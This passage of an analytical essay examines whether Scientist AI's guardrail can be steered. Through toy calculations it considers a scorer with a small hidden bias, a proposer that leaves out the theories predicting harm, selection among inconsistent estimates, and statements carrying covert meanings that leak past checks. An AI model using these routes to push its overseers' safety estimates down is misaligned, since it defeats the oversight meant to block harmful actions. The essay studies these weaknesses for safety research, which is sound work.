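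Whether errors would add up like this depends on how the network estimates likelihoods, and the 2025 proposal allows more than one method. The network could learn what a single observation contributes and then combine the contributions, which is the method most exposed to a repeated bias. *Simulation-based Inference via Langevin Dynamics with Score Matching* (2025) describes this as a common strategy for large samples, because the network never has to process the whole dataset at once.

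Tests give mixed results for a closely related method, which combines many estimates of the gradient of the log posterior, one per observation. *Diffusion posterior sampling for simulation-based inference in tall data settings* (2024) reports that accuracy fell as the number of observations rose, and attributes this to errors accumulating over many uses of the network. In *Error analysis of a compositional score-based algorithm for simulation-based inference*, Touron, Cardoso and colleagues (2025) derived a bound on the combined error and checked it on a simple example where they could calculate every correct value. To their surprise, the error leveled off as observations increased. The method includes a normalizing factor that shrinks roughly as one over the number of observations, which seems to offset the accumulation. A scorer that adds log-likelihoods for Bayes' rule has no such factor,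 so this result gives little reassurance about the case in the table.

Alternatively, the network could take in the whole dataset and estimate the posterior directly. This avoids adding anything up, but the network has to learn how quickly its uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates. Sun, Fang and Nicholls (2026), in *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling*, trained networks on datasets of 5 to 20 observations and tested them on up to 100. In ordinary problems, 25 times as much data makes a posterior five times narrower, so an error that stays the same size becomes five times larger relative to the posterior's width.

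Sun and colleagues improved the results by starting from a conventional statistical estimate and letting the network learn only a correction that shrinks as data accumulates. This gave the network less freedom to put the posterior in the wrong place. On all six standard benchmarks, the method agreed best with reference posteriors at both sizes beyond the training range. But as Sun and colleagues point out, such a correction can't remove a lasting bias in the starting estimate, and a theory about a large part of the world may have no conventional estimate to start from.

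### How reliable learned posteriors and likelihoods are

Hermans and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether these networks give the right amount of uncertainty. They trained networks on seven problems, ranging from a queue of customers to the masses of colliding black holes, with between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations per network. They then simulated new data from known values and checked how often the networks' regions contained the true value. A region given a 95 percent chance of containing the true value should contain it about 95 percent of the time.

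Every method tested was overconfident on at least one problem, including methods that learn the posterior, the likelihood or a ratio of likelihoods. More simulations often helped but didn't guarantee a cautious result. Averaging five separately trained networks consistently made the regions more likely to contain the true value, although the average could still be overconfident. Amortized methods, the kind closest to Scientist AI, tended to be more cautious than those that start again for each dataset.

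Overconfidence is a particular problem for a guardrail that depends on a minority theory. Suppose the three weights in the toy system were cubed and rescaled, exaggerating their differences. C's weight would fall from 20 percent to about 6 percent, and the harm estimate would fall to about 0.08, so the guardrail would allow the action. If C had been the leading theory, the same distortion would have raised the estimate.

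Newer methods do better but still have this problem. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) trained a single model on 30,000 simulations per task to estimate both posteriors and likelihoods. Both were well calibrated on most tasks. But on a task with 92 irrelevant, very noisy measurements, the posterior was clearly overconfident, and the likelihood estimates were overconfident for some measurements and underconfident for others. This task may be the most relevant one, because a broad theory would have to explain data full of irrelevant detail.

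In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), where the hypotheses are programs, a network trained on 5,000 simulations of an oscillator was only mildly overconfident over 200 test cases. However, *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) describes such networks as generally susceptible to overconfidence, and uses the results of calibration tests to correct them after training. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) concludes that researchers cannot obtain perfect posteriors and should concentrate on avoiding overconfidence, because rejecting a true hypothesis is worse than keeping a false one for longer.

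This is good evidence that learned scorers make systematic errors even when the simulator is exactly right, as Hermans and colleagues assumed it was. It isn't evidence of displaced agency, because nothing in these experiments suggests that the errors favored any outcome in the world.

The tests would also have trouble detecting errors that did. Coverage is an average over many datasets, and Hermans and colleagues warn that good coverage guarantees nothing about any single posterior. A network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass perfectly. A network that was accurate on nearly everything but underrated a few dangerous theories could also come very close to passing.

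### When a system optimizes against a learned score

A proposer that learns from a scorer's ratings will also learn from the scorer's mistakes, so it will tend to produce theories that the scorer overrates. The closest experiments are on reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use them to train language models.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on its preferences, then optimized language models against the proxies, either with reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the answers eventually got worse by the gold standard as optimization against the proxy increased.

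For reinforcement learning, the gold-standard reward follows the formula R = d(α − β log d), where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero shows that the reward peaks at about 37 percent of the distance at which the gain has disappeared. The proxy's score can keep rising after the peak, so it can't be relied on to show when the gold-standard reward has started to fall.

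*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the standard, and the same formula fitted the results well. Building the scorer into another network, as Scientist AI does, is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

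More training data for the scorer should help, but nobody has a reliable rule for predicting how much it will help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of human-style comparisons but found no explicit law for the effect.

Two differences make theory scoring less vulnerable. First, a GFlowNet samples theories in proportion to their scores, so a theory that the scorer overrates tenfold gets only ten times its proper relative weight, which may still be very little. But a rich format could contain many overrated theories. Suppose a million bad theories each have a true relative weight of one in a billion, or 0.001 together, compared with 2.5 for A, B and C. If the scorer overrates each of them a thousandfold, their combined relative weight is 1, and they supply almost 29 percent of the answer.

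Second, unlike a human preference, a likelihood is a definite mathematical quantity. Bengio and colleagues argue that because the system can simulate as many training examples as it needs, only computing power limits its accuracy. If so, developers could reduce over-optimization by using more computing power for the scorer. They would have to keep adding more as the proposer improved, since a better proposer would also be better at finding the scorer's remaining errors.

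### Whether limited computing power prevents steering

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that limited computing power would itself discourage hidden agents. The inference machine never has enough capacity to answer every question perfectly, so using some of it on a long-term plan to take over would make its predictions worse elsewhere, and training would penalize those errors. They made this argument mainly about theories that contain agents, but it applies equally to a network with a goal of its own.

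The argument is fairly convincing for a network that works out a new plan every time it receives a question. It is much weaker for a small, fixed bias. A scorer can underrate theories like C just by detecting a feature they share, such as a mechanism by which giving an AI agent more computing power leads to harm, and slightly lowering its estimates.

The scorer would lose very little accuracy. If its random error is about 0.02 nats per observation, adding a constant bias of 0.005 nats on theories like C increases its average squared error on those theories by about 6 percent. If one training example in a hundred involves such a theory, the overall increase is about 0.06 percent, which would be hard to notice among the normal fluctuations of training. Over 500 observations, though, the bias is enough to lower the toy system's harm estimate from 0.204 to 0.047.

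A defender of Scientist AI could reply that applying the bias takes little computation but discovering it takes a lot, because working out which theories to underrate in order to serve a goal would take planning. This is a better argument, but it no longer depends much on limited computing power. A network could do the planning once during training and store the result in its parameters, just as amortized inference stores the results of other long calculations. Limited computing power would then add little protection. The safeguard would be the absence of any training signal that rewards the bias, which consequence invariance is meant to ensure.

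The shortage can itself create a bias. In the same 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that the inference machine will tend to underestimate the likelihood of theories that require a lot of computation, and they see this as useful. The equations of quantum physics are more general than the theories of chemistry, but calculating the behavior of a large molecule from them takes too much work. A system with limited resources would therefore give more weight to chemistry, as human scientists do.

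This preference could be dangerous in a guardrail. A theory in which an action leads to harm through a long chain of specific events may take much more computation to use than one in which nothing unusual happens. The scorer would then underrate the theory that predicts harm, and the harm estimate would be too low, even though the network had no goal. If the theory that predicts harm were the simpler one, the estimate would be too high.

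In the 2024 study of language models, models with less capacity relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer. Adding a correction for length to the training objective didn't reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. A scorer that lacked the resources to add up everything a theory leaves unmentioned might likewise rely on superficial cues, such as the theory's wording.

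Bengio and colleagues would allow for such errors by estimating how uncertain the network's answers are and using a stricter threshold when the uncertainty is large. In the toy system, the threshold would have to fall from 0.10 to below 0.047 to catch the biased estimate. Comparing several networks is one way to measure the uncertainty, but it reveals only the errors on which they differ. If they all had too little computing power and learned the same shortcut, they could all give estimates close to 0.047.

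The 2026 paper proposes a test of whether training might favor dangerous networks by accident. Researchers would choose a harmless stand-in for dangerous behavior and compare networks with about the same training loss. They would check whether anything the training algorithm responds to, such as the gradients or curvature of the loss, predicts which networks show the stand-in. For a scorer, the stand-in could be consistently underrating theories like C. If the prediction worked well, training could concentrate on such scorers even without any information about the consequences of their answers.

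## Steering by choosing which theories are proposed

Suppose the scorer now gives every theory it receives exactly the right weight relative to the others. The proposer still determines which theories the scorer receives. If the proposer never produces theory C, the scorer compares only A and B. They are equally good, so each gets a weight of 0.5, the harm estimate falls from 0.204 to 0.03, and the guardrail allows the action.

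A perfect scorer can repair some faults in a proposer. If the proposer produces A nine times as often as B, the system can ignore the frequencies and weight each distinct theory by its score, which makes A and B equal. This doesn't work for C, because the proposer never produces it for the system to weight. Even if the system put all its weight on B, the more pessimistic of the two remaining theories, it would report only 0.05.

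The table shows what the toy system reports for each selection of theories when the scorer weights the selected ones correctly.

| Theories proposed | Harm estimate | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.204 | Blocks |
| A and B | 0.030 | Allows |
| A and C | 0.307 | Blocks |
| B and C | 0.333 | Blocks |
| A only | 0.010 | Allows |
| B only | 0.050 | Allows |
| C only | 0.900 | Blocks |

Three theories therefore allow seven different answers even when all the scores are correct. If the format permits thousands of theories, some selection of them would come close to almost any number between the lowest and highest predictions, so choosing the theories gives about as much control over the answer as choosing their weights.

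### How often honest sampling misses a theory

A missing theory is weak evidence of steering, because unbiased sampling also misses theories. A proposer that draws theories in proportion to their posterior probability has a 0.8 chance of missing C on each draw. The chance of never drawing C is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, over ten independent draws, and about 1 percent over twenty. When C is never drawn, the guardrail allows the action even though no steering occurred.

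Rarer theories are much easier to miss. A theory with a posterior of 1 percent has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in ten draws, and it takes about 300 draws to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Missing such a theory hardly matters when the threshold is 0.10, since it can add at most 0.01 to the estimate, but it would matter for a guardrail against catastrophes, which would need a far lower threshold.

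Repeated omissions are better evidence. If a proposer generated C half as often as it should, ten draws would miss it about 35 percent of the time instead of 11 percent, and a tester could detect the difference in a hundred trials. But the tester would have to know about C and its correct weight before starting, so this test can't be used for a theory nobody has thought of.

Scientist AI's designers accept that training may miss a whole region of good theories. Supplying every known scientific theory would prevent some omissions, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that the AI will discover better ones.

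A stricter threshold for uncertain answers would help less, because the system estimates its uncertainty from the theories it has found. If several proposers all missed C, their answers would fall between 0.01 and 0.05, and this close agreement would look like a reason for confidence.

### A neural proposer with an exact score

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) tests a neural proposer, DAG-GFlowNet, in a setting where every score can be calculated exactly. Its theories are graphs in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The format forbids loops. The network starts with no arrows and adds them one at a time. Before each step, ordinary code rules out every arrow that would create a loop, so the network cannot produce a forbidden graph.

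The score is the graph's prior times its likelihood, averaged over all settings of the graph's numerical parameters. For the types of model that Deleu and colleagues used, a formula gives this average, so no network has to estimate it. The logarithm of the score is also a sum with one term per variable. Adding an arrow changes only the term for the variable it points to, so the calculation takes little compute.

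With five variables there are 29,281 permitted graphs, few enough to score them all and compute the true posterior. Deleu and colleagues did this for 20 randomly generated problems with 100 data points each. They compared the true and learned probabilities of features such as "this variable directly influences that one", and found them strongly correlated. A neural proposer can therefore come close to the posterior on a small problem. But each feature's probability is a sum over many graphs, so the test could fail to detect that the proposer left out a single graph with a small weight. The test also can't be repeated on a large problem, since ten variables already allow more than 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs.

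On larger problems, proposers did omit theories. On measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells, the best family of equivalent graphs that DAG-GFlowNet found had a lower score than the best one found by a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. Another neural method, BCD Nets, did much worse, producing only two different graphs in 1,000 samples. Nobody has suggested that either network had a goal, so ordinary training alone can make a proposer leave out most of the plausible theories.

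A second protein experiment gives an idea of how much accuracy this can lose. It used 5,400 measurements, some taken after researchers had disturbed particular proteins. The test measured how often a method gave a real arrow a higher probability than a false one, using a graph from earlier biological research to determine which arrows were real. Guessing would score 0.5. The exact posterior, which other researchers had computed, scored 0.816, and DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.700. The network therefore lost more than a third of the exact posterior's advantage over guessing. Since a formula scored the graphs, most of the loss presumably came from how the network sampled them.

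More evidence doesn't necessarily help the proposer. A concentrated posterior limits the damage a slightly biased scorer can do, but Deleu and colleagues found that their network became harder to train as the dataset grew. With a lot of data, one extra arrow can change a graph's score enormously, and the network has to fit these jumps. Scaling the scores down would make them easier to learn, but the network would then learn a different distribution.

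### Selecting among good explanations

The omissions in these experiments were accidental. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) studied deliberate selection. It considers a hypothetical company that uses a discriminatory algorithm, faces complaints and has to explain its decisions. The company can generate many readable explanations and publish the one that looks fairest, without hiding anything inside the explanation itself.

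In their experiments, the algorithm was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. The explanations were rule lists, short sequences of if-then rules. A program called LaundryML searched for rule lists that reproduced the forest's decisions, with penalties for length and for unfairness. Unfairness here means the difference between two groups' rates of favorable predictions. The program ran with 12 settings on each dataset and produced 50 rule lists per run. Aïvodji and colleagues then discarded every list that was more than half as unfair as the forest and chose the most accurate of the rest.

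| | Income prediction | Reoffending prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the random forest | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the chosen rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Decisions on which the two agree | 90.8% | 74.8% |

An auditing tool that ranks inputs by influence placed gender second for the income forest and last for the chosen rule list. Selection worked even better for individual complaints. Aïvodji and colleagues examined 2,634 women whom the forest had rejected and whose neighbors in the data showed a clear gender gap. For each woman, they found a rule list that gave the same decision as the forest but showed no gender gap among similar people.

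This is the closest demonstration of how readable, accurate theories can mislead through selection alone. It doesn't show that a network would select misleading theories unprompted, because the researchers wrote the penalty for unfairness into the search. The deception also depends on an audience that sees one explanation and cannot compare it with others.

A perfect scorer that saw the competing lists would usually reject the misleading one. Suppose a fair-looking list matches 91 percent of the forest's decisions and an unfair one matches 92 percent, and each list predicts its own rate of agreement. Over 1,000 decisions, the unfair list's log-likelihood is about 24 nats higher, which makes its likelihood about 20 billion times higher. But if the proposer supplies only the fair-looking list, the scorer gives that list all the weight.

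A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well. According to *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), fairness, privacy and causal properties can differ significantly between models in such a set. Anyone who cares about one of those properties can therefore choose a model that suits them without giving up accuracy.

Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, examined whether auditors could catch this. In what they call soft manipulation, a developer trains many reasonable models and reports the one that gives the desired answer. In one case, they reversed the estimated effect of climate change on extreme fires by searching among models of California wildfires. Requiring a model to do well on several measures of accuracy reduced the influence of such searches on individual decisions, but didn't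 remove it.

An auditor who has the chosen model's code and data can retrain it and get the same result, so the audit finds nothing wrong. According to Chou and colleagues, the auditor can catch the manipulation if the developer had to register a search plan in advance. Similarly, an auditor of the toy system who read theories A and B and recalculated their scores would find no errors, because the problem lies in the theories the proposer left out.

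Chou and colleagues also tested Reconcile, a neutral algorithm for settling disagreements between two models. It finds groups of cases where the models disagree, checks the actual outcomes, and corrects the model that was further off. It resolved most disagreements, but the result favored the manipulator more often when the opposing model was chosen adversarially than when it was chosen at random. So even a neutral algorithm can give results that depend on who selected the models.

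Some kinds of misleading explanation are easy to detect. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested AXE, a method that checks whether the inputs identified as important in an explanation are enough to predict the model's outputs. AXE detected every case of one attack, in which a discriminatory model gives unbiased outputs on the artificial inputs that explanation tools use. But the check needs an explanation to compare with the model's real outputs, so testers can't apply it to a theory that nobody has proposed.

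### A free generator and a neutral estimator

LawZero replies that the proposer doesn't have to be honest. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that "only the estimator of conditional probabilities must be a paragon of neutrality". They let the generator explore freely, but its output takes effect only if the estimator approves it.

Fornasiere and colleagues compare this arrangement to a court that independently evaluates charges brought by the government. Their model is a proof system in which a verifier checks answers from an untrusted prover. The verifier may be unable to factor a very large number, but it can check factors supplied by the prover by multiplying them. A dishonest prover can withhold the factors but can't make the verifier accept wrong ones.

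The reply works well against false proposals. Suppose the generator falsely suggests that people have safely carried out the proposed action a thousand times. An accurate estimator gives this statement a probability near zero, so it barely affects the answer. It is harder to guard against a generator that suggests only true or plausible statements and leaves out the ones that point to danger.

In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design, the generator is the Explainer. It chooses which statements to consider, both in training and when the system answers users, but it never determines whether they are true. The system samples each statement's truth value according to the Predictor's probabilities.

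One rule requires that if a query mentions somebody's claim, the Explainer must propose the statement that the claim is true. For instance, if the query includes an engineer's warning that the action would disable a safety system, the Explainer has to propose the statement that the action would disable it. This prevents some convenient omissions, but it doesn't help when the warning is missing from the query or when nobody has thought of the danger.

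### When the choice of statement makes no difference

Whether an omission matters depends on what the system does with the proposals. If it averages only over the theories it receives, leaving out C changes the answer to 0.03. If it considers a statement both as true and as false, the law of total probability applies. For any statement S,

P(harm) = P(S) × P(harm | S) + P(not S) × P(harm | not S).

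S doesn't appear on the left side, so a coherent scorer gives the same answer for every choice of S.

| Statement | Probability that it is true | Harm if true | Harm if false | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A is right | 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.204 |
| Theory B is right | 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.307 | 0.204 |
| Theory C is right | 0.2 | 0.900 | 0.030 | 0.204 |
| A coin landed heads | 0.5 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.204 |

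An Explainer can't keep C out of the answer by never mentioning it. If A is false, then either B or C is right, so the harm probability for that case takes C into account. By contrast, a system that averages over only A and B treats C as impossible. The same protection extends to several statements at once, as long as the system covers every combination of true and false.

If the Predictor is coherent, a self-serving Explainer could waste time on irrelevant statements but could not change the correct average. This property gives the 2026 design an advantage over one that averages only over sampled theories, and it is the strongest argument for LawZero's position.

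It could still affect how reliable a small sample is. With many statements, there are too many combinations of truth values to consider them all, so the system has to sample. Suppose it considers only the statement "theory C is right" and samples its truth value ten times. In about 11 percent of cases, none of the ten samples will be "true", and the estimate will then be 0.03. Sampling theories directly carries the same risk.

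With the statement "theory A is right", the estimate from ten samples would fall below 0.10 only about 1 percent of the time. Both statements lead to an average estimate of 0.204, but the other makes a mistaken release about nine times as likely. Designers can reduce this effect by taking more samples or, for a single statement, remove it by calculating both cases and weighting them exactly.

### Selecting among inconsistent estimates

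The protection depends on coherence, and Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice the Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution. Suppose it estimates the probability of harm directly as 0.20. The Explainer could propose either of two statements, each with a probability of 0.5. The first leads to

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20,

which agrees with the direct answer. The second leads to

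0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.06.

An average of 0.08 and 0.04 cannot reach 0.20, so at least one of the Predictor's estimates must be wrong. If the Explainer proposes the second statement, the answer is 0.06 and the guardrail allows the action. This can happen even if the statement is sensible and relevant and the Predictor has no tendency to favor low estimates. The Explainer only has to propose a statement for which the Predictor's error happens to lower the answer.

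A neutral estimator is therefore not enough if "neutral" means only that its errors don't favor any outcome, because selecting among its estimates can still produce a consistent bias. Suppose the estimates for different statements are independent and normally distributed around the correct value of 0.204, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of 100 such estimates is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below the correct value, so choosing it lowers the answer by about 0.075, to 0.129.

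The guardrail would usually still block the action in this example. If the correct harm probability were 0.15, the same selection would produce an estimate of about 0.075, and the guardrail would usually allow the action. Choosing from more estimates lowers the result only slowly. The lowest of ten estimates is on average about 0.046 below the correct value, and the lowest of 10,000 is about 0.116 below. The size of the errors matters more. If their standard deviation were 0.05, choosing the lowest of 100 estimates would lower the toy system's answer to about 0.079.

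Averaging over several statements doesn't solve the problem if the Explainer selected all of them. The ten lowest of the 100 estimates would still average about 0.05 below the correct value. Real errors would differ from this simple model. Similar statements probably lead to similar mistakes, which leaves fewer independent estimates to choose from. But a neural network may occasionally make errors much larger than a normal distribution predicts, and a search would find those.

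Such selection could happen without any intent to cause harm. In 2025, the designers suggested training the system to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in its answer. This aim is sensible when the Predictor is coherent, but it can reward mistakes when the Predictor is not. In the example above, the first statement leaves about 0.68 bits of uncertainty about harm and the second about 0.32 (a fair coin flip has one bit). An Explainer trained this way would select the second statement, which gives the answer of 0.06. Estimates of rare harms would be especially vulnerable, because the easiest way to appear more certain about a rare harm is to report a probability closer to zero.

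Bengio and colleagues would answer that their training objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities, so it should reduce the gap between 0.20 and 0.06. But training corrects only inconsistencies that arise during training, or ones similar enough for the network to generalize to them. If the Explainer rarely proposed the second statement during training, the error could remain until a user's query brought it up.

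The paper's definition of the Predictor also fits poorly with the idea that only the estimator matters. Bengio and colleagues define the Predictor's output as the full prediction, including any averaging over the Explainer's statements. Their theorem about the rarity of dangerous Predictors therefore applies to the combined result when the system uses the Explainer. A neutral Predictor paired with a selective Explainer could count as dangerous under this definition, so the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare has to cover both networks.

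### What research on untrusted provers has proved

The proof-system analogy is most convincing when the verifier can check the prover's work, as it can when the prover supplies the factors of a number. It can't check in this way an estimate that an action has a 20 percent chance of causing harm. Research on AI debate tries to extend the idea to such questions. Two AI systems argue about an answer, breaking it into smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

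A dishonest debater can also argue selectively by breaking an easy question into claims that are too hard to check, at least one of which is false. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. A debater could claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that no range contains one. Both sides would know that at least one of the claims about ranges is false, but neither could tell which.

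Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a way around this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover breaks the question into claims, and an estimator gives each claim a probability. The prover then chooses one claim to examine further and has to say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, earning points only if it is right. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

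The estimator can now answer obscure arguments by expressing uncertainty. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, it gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover uses the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01, so a prover that cannot find the flaw gains very little by hiding it.

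Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results about this protocol. First, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can correctly answer every smaller question in the argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims cause only small changes in the conclusion. Second, for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that wins on average, whether or not the argument is stable. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected.

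Stability means that if each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a constant. In an example from the paper, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. The findings of one sixth of all studies would have to be reversed to overturn that conclusion, which gives ρ = 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be true is less stable, with ρ = 10.

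The second result supports LawZero's view that a trusted estimator can use an untrusted prover. But the theorem's setting differs from the Scientist AI setting because its estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover and may run the prover as part of its own calculation. The guarantee wouldn't cover an Explainer much more capable than the Predictor.

The required computing power also rises steeply with q, the number of claims the estimator has to consider at once in each round. The bound includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is about 33,000 for five claims and more than a billion for ten. Long arguments also need more computing power because the reward guaranteed to an honest prover is small. With ρ = 4 and a depth of three, the theorem guarantees an average of only 1/256. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's gains well below that, and the computing power it needs grows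 with the inverse square of the gain it allows.

The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. A prover that was honest about almost everything but misleading about a few dangerous actions would lose little reward, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The Predictor's guarantees have the same limitation.

The final difference is what happens when an argument fails. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. For a guardrail, this is true if the prover has to show that an action is harmless, because a failed argument leaves the action blocked. If the prover has to show that the action is dangerous, a failed argument lets it through, so a prover could get a dangerous action approved by deliberately arguing badly.

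## When the network decides what a permitted theory means

So far we have assumed that every statement in a theory has its plain meaning, but a format can't guarantee this. Its rules determine which strings of words or symbols may appear in a theory, and ordinary code can enforce them. But what a string implies about the world depends on how it is interpreted.

If the theory is a program, a fixed interpreter determines what it predicts. Suppose a short program sets the probability of harm to 0.30 when a variable called pump_broken is true and to 0.03 when it is false. Every computer that runs the program gets the same result, and a reader can work it out by hand. The same is true of a numerical equation. But the program doesn't determine what pump_broken refers to. If a flow sensor sets the variable, people can inspect the sensor, but if a neural network sets it, the variable refers to whatever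 the network has learned to detect.

When theories consist of natural-language statements, the network determines both whether each statement is true and what follows from it. For example, the sentence "the backup pump is broken" is either true or false and mentions no agents or goals, so it would pass any reasonable format check. But suppose the network has learned to use it to mean "someone is likely to check this answer", and then receives two queries about the same plant, with the pump in the same condition.

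| | Probability of the sentence | Harm if true | Harm if false | Answer | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check is likely | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.273 | Blocks |
| A check is unlikely | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.057 | Allows |

For the second query, a reader would see a sensible explanation that the risk is low because the pump is probably working. Both rows obey the law of total probability, so a coherence check would find nothing wrong. The probability of a broken pump follows a different fact about the world here, so this scorer also differs from one that always puts that probability too low.

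The 2026 version of Scientist AI doesn't have a fixed interpreter. Its causal models are defined mathematically as programs, but the Predictor never runs them. Bengio and colleagues also point out that different-looking programs can mean the same thing, and that the system has to learn to recognize when they do.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

The best evidence about this problem comes from concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on concepts that people have named. One network looks at a picture of a bird and estimates whether it has black wings, a hooked beak and so on. A second network then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Researchers call it leakage when the estimate of a concept carries information that isn't part of the concept's stated meaning.

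Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced leakage with concepts that should have been useless. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. The second network should have done no better than guessing, but it got 69 percent right. The first network gave each image a slightly different probability of being a 4, depending on its shape, and the second network learned to use those differences. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the first network before introducing the odd-or-even task, so nothing had rewarded it for passing on the extra information.

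Leakage grows when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had named concepts for only two of them. The best possible score using only the true values of those two is 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.999 because its values for the two concepts also carried information about the missing quantity. Adding an unnamed component for that quantity didn't stop the leakage. In a separate test on digits, removing correlations between the concepts didn't stop it either.

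*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains how the first network can encode extra information in its concept estimates for the second network to use. Cats and dogs, for example, both have fur and tails. If the first network gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs, the second network can tell them apart by comparing the two numbers. Training encourages this because the concept estimates get only slightly worse while the final answers get much better.

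They tested it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. In training one model, they weighted errors about concepts a hundredth as much as errors about species. It identified 82.1 percent of the birds correctly but got all 112 concepts right on only 0.1 percent of the images. A model could get each concept right 94 percent of the time and still score that low, if its errors were independent. The stronger evidence is that models trained this way got worse at naming the species when Havasi and colleagues replaced the estimated concepts with the true ones, because the correction erased the code.

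Their remedy was to pass on only yes-or-no values and to predict the concepts one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account. This model got every concept right on 81.4 percent of the images and the species right on 81.7 percent, although it took roughly five times as long to train. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that leakage still occurs with yes-or-no values, though less. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a good deal about an image.

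### Recent measurements and remedies

Concept models are trained so that each component predicts its concept, but usually nothing prevents the component from holding other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a penalty for any information in a component that its concept's true value doesn't explain. To measure this leakage, they left some relevant attributes off the list of concepts. They then calculated how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the components removed, beyond what the true concept values revealed. The table compares an ordinary concept model with one trained under the strongest penalty.

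| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, with penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple rendered scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

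On the two simple datasets, the penalty removed all measurable leakage but also most of the accuracy. The ordinary models had apparently depended on information not covered by their named concepts. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the leakage remained. Leakage fell by more than a third on the bird dataset and by half on the animal dataset, both of which had little to begin with. Almudévar and colleagues accept that removing leakage completely is still difficult when images vary a lot.

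The ordinary and penalized models predicted the concepts about equally well (96.3 and 95.8 percent on the birds). Checking whether a network gives a statement the right truth value therefore doesn't show whether that value also encodes other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team within the concept "young". It proposes a more direct test, predicting the answer using only the concepts least related to it. If the network's estimates of those concepts predict the answer much better than their true values do, the estimates are leaking information.

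A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four types of concept model as how much more the estimated concepts revealed about the answer than the true ones did. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth scored 0.0017 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A theory-based system could have the same problem if its statements kept exactly their stated meanings but its answers barely depended on them.

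Larger vocabularies may make leakage harder to control. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) argues that the risk of leakage rises with the number of concepts a task needs. It arranges concepts in a hierarchy so that each prediction uses fewer of them. A theory about a large part of the world would need far more statements than any of these models has concepts.

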